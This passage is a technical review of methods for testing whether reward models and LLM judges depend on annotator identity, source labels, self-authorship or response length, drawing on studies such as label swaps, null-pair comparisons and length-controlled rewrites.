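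Zheng and colleagues traced the sensitivity to the shared embedding. When they gave the weights a separate embedding, the drop after the swap shrank from 4.64 points to 0.02, but the model remained 0.50 points behind the one with shared weights. On a second dataset, the same change reduced the drop only from 1.20 points to 0.43, so the shared embedding does not explain all of it. None of the six methods beat shared weights on all three video datasets and all three measures, although two had small gains on KuaiRand-27K.

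A personalised preference model could fail in the same way if it uses one embedding for several purposes. The audit also shows why an evaluator should swap identities after training. A model trained on a fixed shuffle learns the new assignment, much as the news models learned to use the wrong users' histories.

A finding of no gain is convincing only if the test could have detected a gain. Zheng and colleagues therefore planted artificial preferences by strengthening one kind of content for each user, and checked whether they could identify that kind from the learned weights. From the weakest planted preferences to the strongest, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 1.00 on KuaiRand-27K and from 0.57 to 0.89 on Tsinghua ShortVideo. Preferences weaker than the planted ones could still have escaped detection, so their conclusion that real user-specific preferences are absent goes too far.

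### Shuffling the choices in a person's own history

Another way to hold topics fixed is to keep the person's own history and shuffle only their judgements. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, Gupta (2026) gave two language models 24 ratings by each user and asked them to predict that user's ratings of other items on a scale from 1 to 5. Gupta then shuffled the 24 ratings among the items, keeping the items, their descriptions, the input length and the user's mix of high and low ratings the same. Of the 400 users, 200 had rated coats and 200 had rated films. The table shows the average absolute error, so lower is better.

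| Prediction method | Coats | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, real history | 1.074 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-4B, shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 0.957 |
| Phi-4, real history | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Phi-4, shuffled ratings | 1.115 | 0.950 |
| Always the user's average rating | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| Always the user's median rating | 0.923 | 0.817 |

Shuffling clearly increased both models' errors on coats, by 0.144 for Qwen and 0.205 for Phi. The models therefore used the link between coats and ratings, and a change of topic cannot explain the result. The effects on films were much smaller, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Sensitivity to the right information again did not guarantee a useful prediction. Qwen was still less accurate on coats than a rule that always predicts the user's average rating, and both models did worse on films than either simple rule.

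The shuffle also does not show that a model has learned anything personal. If everyone likes warm coats, a model can learn this from the real ratings but not from the shuffled ones, so the real ratings help predict anyone's ratings. Gupta makes this point, and it applies equally to preference models. Shuffling Ana's choices removes information about her taste and also examples of what people in general consider a good answer. Comparing Ana's history with the unshuffled history of another person who judged the same pairs would help separate the two, and the overlapping prompts in Community Alignment make this possible for some annotators.

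### Evidence from preference models

The preference version of this test reverses the chosen and rejected labels in an annotator's history, as in the mirror-user test. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran it on datasets with simulated users, for reward models that read past choices as part of their input. Reversing the labels changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct.

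The models had made some use of the histories. On UF-P-2, including them raised the training accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 48% to 97%, but its test accuracy was only 53%. The model had apparently used the histories to memorise the training choices, for example by recognising which questions a user had asked, rather than to learn what the user preferred. Replacing the whole history might have greatly lowered its accuracy on the training data, which would have suggested that it had learned the user's preferences.

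Wang and colleagues propose a different method, which uses each past choice to adjust a few of the model's weights before it scores new responses. They prove, for a simplified version of the model, that reversing the labels on those choices also reverses the adjustment. If the margin is m without a history and m + d with one, reversing the history makes it m − d. A correct prediction flips only if d is larger than the size of m, meaning that the history affects the margin more than everything else does. About 78% of correct predictions flipped with this method. The method builds in the reversal, so these flips are weaker evidence than its test accuracy, which was 75% on UF-P-2, compared with 50% for a model without user information. All of these results are for simulated users, whose tastes are more consistent than real people's.

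For real people, the evidence is much weaker. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) modelled each user's scoring rule in PRISM and Community Alignment as the sum of a shared part and a personal part. Scoring a user's pairs with their own rule was no more accurate than using another person's. On Community Alignment, removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, and the result was similar for users with over 200 pairs. For 60 new users, learning a personal part from 5 to 50 of their pairs never beat the shared rule.

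The method could find strong personal preferences when they existed. Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy was 88% with personal rules and 57% with a single shared rule. But their model can only reweight features from one existing reward model, so it could miss weaker tastes and tastes that those features don't represent.

They also found an error in the published code for LoRe, a personalised reward model they used as their baseline. The code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could reach about 98% accuracy by detecting the brackets, and accuracy fell to about 59% after the correction. Because the error also led the model to learn almost the same scoring rule for everyone, swapping annotators would have barely changed the 98% accuracy, which would have exposed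 the problem.

Several other personalised reward models may also make little use of information about the user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), reward models including PAL, VPL and LoRe each picked the best of 64 responses. Giving every user another user's parameters or past choices changed the picks' average ROUGE-L score by at most 0.0008. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes in individual picks could cancel out in the average, but the users' own information brought no overall advantage on this task.

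P-GenRM, which infers a persona from a user's history, is a partial exception. On PRISM, it lost 7.7 points when it had to rely on similar users' preferences, but it beat the same team's reward model without user information by only 2.0 points. Most of the drop was therefore harm, as in the news test. On Chatbot Arena, it lost 5.8 points and its gain over the model without user information was 5.5, so nearly all of the drop was the loss of a real improvement. P-GenRM and that model differ in how they were built, so these gains may not come entirely from the user information.

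### Which comparisons to run, and what they cost

No single comparison can distinguish all these explanations. The first three comparisons below use one frozen model and measure sensitivity. The next two need further training and measure gain, and the last checks whether the test can detect personal preferences.

| Comparison | What it tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Own identity and a random donor's | Sensitivity to anything that differs between people | Scoring the test set once per derangement |
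| Own history and a similar donor's or a composite | Sensitivity beyond topic | Comparing all histories, then scoring the test set again |
| Own history with real and shuffled choices | Sensitivity to the choices themselves | Scoring the test set once per shuffle |
| Model with identity and model trained without it | Gain for annotators in the training data | At least one more training run per seed |
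| The same two models on unseen annotators | Gain for new people | Training both again with some annotators held out |
| Data with and without planted preferences | Whether the test can detect a personal effect | One training run per strength of preference |

The model trained without annotator identity should have the same data, settings and tuning as the personalised one, and each needs to be trained with several seeds. Before a model with ID tokens or learned embeddings can be tested on an unseen annotator, it must fit an identity for that annotator from a few of their choices, which must be kept separate from the test pairs.

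If money is short, the most important addition to a simple swap is a model trained without annotator identity, because only a comparison with that model shows whether personalisation improves predictions. A developer who wants to serve new users should run this comparison on unseen annotators from the start. *Less Is Personal* applies a similar principle when selecting records for a user profile, counting a record as specific to the user only if the complete profile also improves on having no profile.

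Computing time varies widely. The models and tests that Romanova and colleagues added when revising their study took 23 hours on a single graphics processor, 14 for evaluation and 9 for training. Orlikowski and colleagues trained each version of their model 30 times to detect small differences. Thirty runs took about 15 hours for the intimacy ratings, at about 30 minutes each, and over 220 hours for the safety ratings with demographics, at more than seven hours each.

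## Testing dependence on the source of a response

A response's real source is the model or person that wrote it, and its displayed source is the one shown on its label. The swap test works well for displayed sources because an evaluator can change the label and leave the text alone. Replacing GPT-4's answer with a person's also changes the wording, the length and probably the quality, so the test does not suit real sources well.

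Source labels matter mainly for pairwise judges, whose prompts sometimes name the models that wrote the responses, and for agents that choose among search results. Most reward models receive no source label, but they can still infer the source from a response's style. A reward model can then beat chance just by always preferring the source that usually wins.

### Crossing texts, labels and positions

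To isolate the effect of a label, each text has to appear under each label in each position. For two texts and two labels, this takes four runs:

| Run | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text A, "human" | Text B, "AI" |
| 2 | Text B, "AI" | Text A, "human" |
| 3 | Text A, "AI" | Text B, "human" |
| 4 | Text B, "human" | Text A, "AI" |

A judge that always picks text A chooses the human label in runs 1 and 2 and the AI label in runs 3 and 4. A judge that always picks the first position chooses the human label in runs 1 and 4 and the AI label in runs 2 and 3. Both choose each label half the time, so neither seems to prefer either label. A judge that always follows the human label chooses it in all four runs. To count flips, the evaluator compares run 1 with run 3 and run 2 with run 4, because only the labels differ within each pair.

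Correct labels alone cannot show whether a judge's preference depends on the stated source. In runs 1 and 2, text A always has the human label, so a judge that prefers text A regardless of its label seems to prefer human authors.

The two labels always change together, so the design cannot show whether "human" helps a text or "AI" hurts it. Runs without labels give a rough answer, although adding any label can itself affect a judge.

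### Labelling work as the judge's own

When a judge scores one item at a time, position cannot affect the score, so the evaluator only has to pair each label with each real source. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten language models. To avoid material with a recognisable writing style, the study had each model choose 20 story constraints from 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored these sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A label described each set as the judge's own selection or as another language model's.

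| Who really chose the set | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly only raised scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

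Chae and colleagues matched each judge's own sets with other models' sets that the judge had scored about the same without labels. This matching removed from the comparison any self-preference in the unlabelled scores, so the small effect of the real source is not good evidence that judges treat their own work fairly.

Sets of story constraints are also unlike the responses that preference models usually judge, so the researchers repeated the test on research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a single style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A label can therefore affect how a judge assesses a text without raising every score.

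### Human and AI authorship labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, compared human and language-model evaluators on the same task. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each passage's style. Evaluators picked the version that better matched the named style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw reversed ones. The table shows how often evaluators chose GPT-4's version.

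| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Labelling GPT-4's text as human-written and Queneau's as AI-generated raised the share choosing GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. Among both people and models, the correct labels lowered GPT-4's share slightly more than the reversed labels raised it.

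The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so a famous author's name could explain part of the effect. The models responded about as strongly to the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". Haverals and Martin did not repeat this check with people, so Queneau's name may have contributed to the 13.7-point effect in people.

One style was a lipogram, a text that avoids the letter e, but GPT-4's version contained nine e's. The models still chose it in 23 of 36 runs when it was labeled human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labeled correctly. People chose it less often under the false label (6 of 33 times) than under the correct one (12 of 31). The numbers are small, but they suggest that people relied more on the rule when they could check it.

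In a second experiment, 14 models each compared versions written by all 14 models with Queneau's. Reversing the labels raised the AI versions' share of choices by 25.8 percentage points, and the judges changed their choice in 32.5% of comparisons. These figures imply that about 29% of choices moved towards the text with the human label and about 3% moved away from it. Random variation between runs would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction.

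### Net shifts and flips

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) swapped labels on 100 pairs from each of two datasets, one of answers to questions and one of short stories, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They define their "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first response. That calculation misses flips in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

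They conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for the last step is weak. All four shifts between "language model" and "unknown source" were in the same direction, but each was only 4 or 5 points, and five flips give an exact p-value of 0.06 even if they all went the same way. The evidence for the largest shift between sources is much stronger. Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled as human and the other as a language model's, and 61% when the labels were swapped. This 22-point difference is significant however many flips cancelled out.

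The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict, but none of the reasons mentioned the labels, so reading a judge's explanations cannot replace a swap.

### Swapping sources for search agents

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the full crossed design on 12 models acting as agents that choose products, hotels or research papers. The source here is the website an item comes from rather than the author of a response. For each model, the researchers paired an item from a website it tended to favour with one from a website it tended to avoid, and both items met the same requirements. They then swapped the website names and addresses, and presented each pair in both orders.

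In every test, agents chose the item with the favoured website's label more often than the item with the other label. The difference ranged from 2.5 percentage points, for Llama 4 Scout choosing hotels, to 64.7, for Llama 4 Maverick choosing products. If an agent always picks one of the two items, a difference of 64.7 points means it picked the one with the favoured label 82% of the time. The tests used pairs of websites that the model already treated differently, so two random websites would usually produce a smaller difference.

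Song and colleagues also showed that preference training can create this dependence even when every training choice is correct, because models learn to use the source as a shortcut for quality. They invented pairs of websites, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products in which the preferred choice was always the better product. When the better product had the label of one website in each pair, such as Kelto, 80% of the time, the models later chose that label 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the training share was 20%, they chose it 25% to 28% of the time, and at 50% they had no clear preference.

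An agent may also use the source to guess missing information. With the same suitable price added to both products, five models chose the favoured website's product 3 to 28 points less often. If a website tends to have lower prices, relying on its name is reasonable when the price is missing, but not when both prices are known.

### Identity prefixes

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested trained reward models by putting a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of a response, so that the text indicated something about its supposed author. The models took two responses as input at once, and the researchers compared the scores for the two possible orders to cancel position effects.

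They use two measures. The win-rate deviation puts different prefixes in front of the same response:

ω = w(p₁, p₂) − 0.5,

where w is the share of responses for which the model prefers the copy with prefix p₁ to the copy with prefix p₂. It is zero if the model has no overall preference between the prefixes. The accuracy deviation uses ordinary preference pairs:

α = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none),

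where acc(p₁, p₂) is the model's accuracy when the chosen response has prefix p₁ and the rejected response has prefix p₂.

Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, using the community's votes as preferences. Given two copies of the same response, the model preferred the one with the woman prefix to the one without a prefix 98.8% of the time. Its accuracy without prefixes was 79.05%, and the table shows how prefixes changed it.

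| Prefix on the chosen response | Prefix on the rejected response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Woman | −17.96 |
| None | Man | −3.66 |
| Man | Woman | −9.16 |
| Woman | Man | +5.81 |
| Woman | Woman | −0.10 |

The 98.8% win rate and the 18-point loss do not measure a preference for women, because adding "I am a woman." also makes the response four words longer and gives it a personal opening. The man prefix makes the same changes, and it beat no prefix 93% of the time, so much of the 98.8% win rate could come from adding any sentence of this kind.

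Comparing the woman prefix with the man prefix is more informative because both have the same form and number of words. The woman prefix won 90% of these comparisons. Swapping the prefixes, so that the woman prefix was on the rejected response instead of the chosen one, lowered accuracy from about 85% to 70%. This drop is good evidence that the model was sensitive to the stated gender.

A prefix can have a high win rate even if it has only a small effect on the scores. The two copies of a response are otherwise identical, so a consistent increase in score is enough to win every time, however tiny it is. Copies with the man prefix beat copies without it 93% of the time, but adding the prefix only to the rejected response lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

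The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on the Reddit data generally preferred "I am black." to "I am white.", while those trained on Anthropic's data tended to prefer the reverse. The models trained on Anthropic's data also preferred no prefix to any gender prefix, perhaps because a chatbot's answers rarely begin with one. The underlying language models had different preferences before training but similar ones after training on the Reddit data, which also suggests that the preferences came mainly from the data.

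Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training pairs with random prefixes, which greatly reduced the changes in accuracy. The models remained about as accurate on ordinary pairs.

### Adjusting for quality with regression

For real sources, the main difficulty is that a judge may prefer its own responses because they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, address this by comparing each judge's scores with human scores for the same responses. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being rated, their regression is

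judge's score = a + b × human score + s × own + f × family + error.

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The constant a allows for lenient and strict judges, and b measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The coefficient s is the extra score a judge gives its own responses over equally good ones by unrelated models. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, a response with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

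Three trained annotators scored each response from nine models to 596 prompts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than the human scores would predict. Because the study used 90% confidence intervals, about one of the nine judges would be expected to show a significant bias for or against its own responses by chance.

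Noise in the human scores can also look like self-preference. It makes the estimate of b too low, so part of the real difference in quality can be counted as an effect of the source. A model that writes unusually good responses may then seem to favour itself even if it judges fairly. This is a concern here because the annotators' agreement was low by one standard measure, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three gave the same score in 81% of cases, and alpha can be low when most scores are similar.

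### Equal-quality pairs and null pairs

Another approach is to compare only responses of similar quality. In Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 20 models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The test then had three steps:

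1. Each judge compared its own answers with equal-quality answers by other models, in both orders. Its own rate is the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times.
2. It compared pairs of equal-quality answers by two other models, called null pairs. One answer in each was the designated target, and the null rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the target both times.
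3. Self-preference is the own rate minus the null rate.

The null rate replaces 50% as the baseline because a judge that often follows position will rarely pick the same answer in both orders.

| Judge | Own rate | Null rate | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

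Yang and colleagues used a binomial test against chance, a two-proportion z-test comparing the rate at which a model chose its own answers with the null rate, and a bootstrap interval. They counted a result as significant if at least two of the three agreed. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no preference either way. The pairs are not independent because they all come from the same 100 questions, but the two most extreme results were still clearly different from zero when the intervals allowed for this. The paper's figures for separate types of task contradict each other, so only the overall results are usable.

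Subtracting the null rate cannot remove general preferences for style or length, although the researchers argue that it does. Their definition includes every null pair twice, with each answer as the target once, so the null rate is half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself. Its rate for its own answers is 100% and its null rate is 50%, so the method reports a self-preference of 50 percentage points even though the judge chooses only by length.

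The quality scores are a further limitation, because they depend on how two language models rate answers. Three experts grouped the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher.

### Comparing several judges on the same texts

If every judge tends to prefer a model's text, the model's own preference for it doesn't show that it favors its own writing. Comparing judges can control for this shared preference. Suppose models A and B each choose between a human text and a model's text, and the table shows how often each picks the model's text.

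| Author of the model's text | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 55% |

Judge A picks its own text 20 points more often than model B's, but judge B also prefers model A's text by 20 points. The two cells where a model judges its own text average 67.5%, as do the other two. After adjusting for each text's and each judge's average pick rate, the self-preference effect is zero.

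Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this method to data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five language models had written descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five had chosen between these descriptions and human ones. Żatuchin fitted the model

share = overall average + author effect + judge effect + g × own + error,

where g is the own-model premium. To test it, he compared the observed premium with those from all 120 ways of assigning the five judges to the five authors.

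The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6 and a p-value of 0.14. A large average premium is unlikely, because the test had a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points, but the test could easily have missed one of 2 points. The judges' shared preference for model-written text was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

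The choice of statistical unit made a large difference. When Żatuchin treated the 21,828 individual choices as the data and allowed only for repeated items, the pooled premium appeared highly significant. But the shares for different combinations of author and judge varied about four times as much as expected from random choices, partly because repeated runs of the same combination could give quite different results. The number of models limits the evidence more than the number of choices does, so adding models to such a study is more useful than adding trials.

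Position effects could also have made Llama 3.1 70B look biased against its own text. It picked its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than the other judges picked them, but it decided 72% of these comparisons by position, compared with an average of 26% for the other judges. Among the items that each judge decided the same way in both orders, Llama picked its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other judges did.

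### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some studies report individual judges and others report an average. Yang and colleagues' 20 self-preference scores average only 1.7 points, since strong preferences in both directions nearly cancel out. That is close to Żatuchin's 1.9 points, although the two measures differ. Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern in their unlabelled test when they let self-preference differ between judges. It was not significant on average, but judges varied substantially around that average.

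The studies also use different baselines. Żatuchin compares a model's choices with those of other judges, so a model's preference for its own text counts as self-preference only if it is stronger than the other judges' preference for that text. Yang and colleagues use quality scores from two models, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues use scores from people. If all language models share a taste for a polished style that people don't value, several models can appear to favour themselves when compared with human scores, but not under Żatuchin's method.

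The studies also offered different alternatives. In Żatuchin's data, a model chose between a model's text and a human's, whereas Yang and colleagues compared one model's answer with another's. Features that all models share may dominate the first comparison. The studies tested different models too, and Żatuchin's five all date from 2024 or earlier, so his result does not rule out self-preference in a newer judge.

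Evidence on whether models prefer responses from related models is also mixed. Żatuchin found no sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's texts, but one pair of related models is very little evidence. He cites two other studies in which judges favoured responses from their own model family by 3 to 12 points.

To find out whether a particular judge favours its own responses, a developer has to test that judge. Rewriting both responses in the same style is the closest available substitute for swapping the real source. Żatuchin reports that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. The rewriting may change quality as well as style, so it needs the same checks as any other edit.

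### The language model a reward model starts from

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model and so belongs to that model's family. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different starting models for RewardBench 2 and found that the starting model affected the reward model's abilities, even within one family. They also report that a reward model used to train a chatbot should come from the same lineage as the chatbot, because otherwise the chatbot can turn out much worse, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score.

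This does not show that reward models prefer responses from their own family, because a reward model from another family may be worse at distinguishing good from bad responses by an unfamiliar chatbot. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could train reward models from several families on the same data and have each one score the same responses from all of those families. Comparing the models' scores would show whether each favours its own family, and measuring accuracy on pairs where both responses come from the same source would show whether each ranks familiar responses better.

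### What reward models memorise about sources

The methods so far concern how a trained model treats a source. Verhoeven and colleagues instead asked what reward models learn from particular preference pairs, using a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, it is

average probability of the recorded choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not.

If models trained on a pair give the recorded choice a probability of 95% and models not trained on it give 40%, the 55-point difference means the models had to be trained on the pair to predict the choice. If the probabilities are 95% and 90%, the models could mostly predict the choice from the rest of the data. A small difference can also mean that the models predict the choice poorly whether or not they trained on the pair, so the researchers analyse both probabilities as well as the difference.

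The researchers trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. All of a participant's pairs stayed together, so a model could not learn someone's taste from some pairs and use it on others. The researchers then described every response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal to answer, and added the datasets' own information about users and sources. A small neural network predicted the probabilities and the memorisation score from these features. They used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features according to how much each contributed.

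Verhoeven and colleagues analyze PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses. They call the generating model the strongest determinant in their results section, but in their discussion they rank it second, after the difference between the scores a participant gave the two responses. That difference was also part of the training loss for PRISM, so it is unsurprising that it predicts how well the reward models fit their training data.

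The reward models were not given the name of the generating model, so they must have picked up its characteristics from the text. They favoured some sources over others, roughly in line with people's preferences. When a usually favoured source lost a comparison, the models were much less accurate on new pairs than on pairs they had trained on. They seem to have learned which sources usually win and then memorised the exceptions. But some sources also write better responses, so the models may have favoured them partly for their quality rather than their source.

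All the responses in Community Alignment come from one model, so the reward models could not depend on source. Information about users mattered more there, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed, but nearly all had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore conclude that the models memorised a trait of that wave. Since education and recruitment wave almost coincide, the data cannot fully separate their effects.

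In both datasets, the reward models relied more on length and complexity for unseen pairs than for pairs in their training data. The researchers call this overgeneralisation. The models learned that longer responses usually win and memorised cases where a shorter one won. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had a short chosen response, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models easily predicted a preference for responses that did what the user asked but had to memorise many of the cases where a refusal won.

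A smaller repeat of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, so the results do not depend on one size of model. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. In PRISM, the features explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen pairs and 39% of the variation in memorisation. In Community Alignment, they explained 38% and 33%.

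Verhoeven and colleagues warn that these attributions are associations, not causal estimates. SHAP explains the small network that predicts the reward models' performance, not the reward models themselves. If one source tends to write longer responses, SHAP divides the credit between source and length, and neither share estimates the effect of changing one without the other. The researchers suggest holding out all responses from some generating models when testing reward models. If accuracy fell on the held-out sources, an evaluator could add a few of their responses to the training data, as Geva and colleagues did for individual writers, to check whether the reward model had relied on knowing the source.

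## Testing dependence on response length

Length is harder to vary on its own than a source label, because a longer text usually says more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a lengthening edit with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short answer names three benefits in 10 words. The long one has 41 words and names the same three, but it also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and sounds more technical. A reward model that scores the long answer higher might be responding to the extra words, the extra advice or the style.

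The table lists five designs for testing dependence on length.

| Design | What stays fixed | What can still leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate scores with length | Nothing | Quality, topic and anything else that varies with length |
| Regress scores on length and other features | The other features in the regression | Features left out, and effects that are not linear |
| Compare the same content at two lengths | The intended meaning | Added information, changes of style, traces of the rewriting |
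| Compare different content at one length | Length, approximately | Differences in style and density |
| Compare a short correct, a long correct and an incorrect answer | The question and the final answer of the two correct texts | Errors, information and style added while lengthening |

### Correlation and regression

A correlation between score and length is easy to compute, but it can appear even if length does not affect a model's scores. Reber and colleagues showed this with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, which should not depend on the review's length. They sampled the reviews in steps, so that long ones were positive more often at each step. The gap between the classifier's average scores for long and short reviews grew each time, although the classifier never changed. When they rewrote reviews to change only their length, the estimated effect of length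 stayed near zero.

The choice of prompts can also create a correlation between length and score, for example if essay requests get higher scores than questions that ask for a date. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.32 (ignoring signs) for five reward models, using pooled responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) calculates the correlation separately within each AlpacaEval prompt, also for five reward models, and reports an average of 0.10. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for preference pairs, since both responses answer the same prompt.

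Regression can adjust for such influences, as in the earlier tests of self-preference. The length coefficient is the change in score associated with extra length when the other features stay the same. Evaluators also use regression to correct benchmark results for length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the length-controlled win rate, which evaluators calculate by fitting a regression model to a judge's verdicts and removing the length term from its predictions.

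The estimated effect of length depends on which other features the regression includes. Suppose a reward model gives two points for each correct fact and nothing for length, and a fact takes about 50 words. A regression of reward on length alone will show an increase of about four points per 100 words. Adding the number of facts to the regression brings the length coefficient down to about zero. But if every fact takes exactly 50 words, length is proportional to the number of facts, and no regression can separate their effects.

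Lamparth and colleagues define a model's "linear reliance" on length as the coefficient on length in a regression of this kind. They stress that the coefficient describes an association in one dataset and can change when the responses come from a different source. It is therefore not a causal effect or a fixed property of the reward model.

### The same content at two lengths

Bharadwaj and colleagues edited responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For length, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They then told it to lengthen each answer and change nothing else, and finally to shorten the longer version. The test compared the longer version with the shortened one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

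The researchers tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models as judges. They report two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Across the five features, models preferred the exaggerated version in just over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The results varied widely by feature. The reward models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, much as people did, but the version with more jargon only 47.5% of the time.

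The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7% (30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority). People's preference for the shorter version is unlikely to be chance (p of about 0.003), but the models' preference for the longer one is less certain. With 89 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 10 points, so the models' true rate could be barely above 50%. The 26-point gap between models and people is much better evidence of a problem than the 60.1% alone.

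Agreement on individual pairs is harder to interpret because the human votes were noisy. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three people chose the same response in only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing by coin toss would all agree on about 22, although this comparison is rough because the voters could also declare a tie. When a model disagrees with a two-to-one vote, the vote may be less reliable than the model.

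Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use flips to decide whether length determined a particular verdict. For a pair A and B, they write several versions of A with about the length of B, and several versions of B with about the length of A. They add or remove filler, repeat or cut sentences and paraphrase, and a classifier checks that the meaning has survived. Each new version then competes with the other, unedited response. The flip ratio is

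F = number of reversed preferences / number of comparisons.

With four versions of each response and five reversals, F is 5/8, or 0.63. A pair with a ratio above 0.5 counts as length-biased.

The rule lacks a placebo edit, such as a paraphrase of the same length. If A and B have almost the same score, careless paraphrasing could reverse most of the comparisons, and the pair would count as length-biased even if length had no effect on the model's scores. Kim and colleagues then use the flagged pairs for training. If shortening A makes it score below B, the shortened A goes into the training data as the rejected response. That label comes from the reward model's own scores, so it could be wrong if the shortening removed a useful detail.

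### Rewriting twice

To cancel out the traces that a rewriting model leaves, evaluators can rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues did with film reviews. For a response that starts short, the estimated effect of length is

r(lengthened version) − r(lengthened version, shortened again).

If a response starts long, the first rewrite shortens it and the second lengthens it again. The average effect of shortening long responses can differ from that of lengthening short ones, so Reber and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which effect is of interest.

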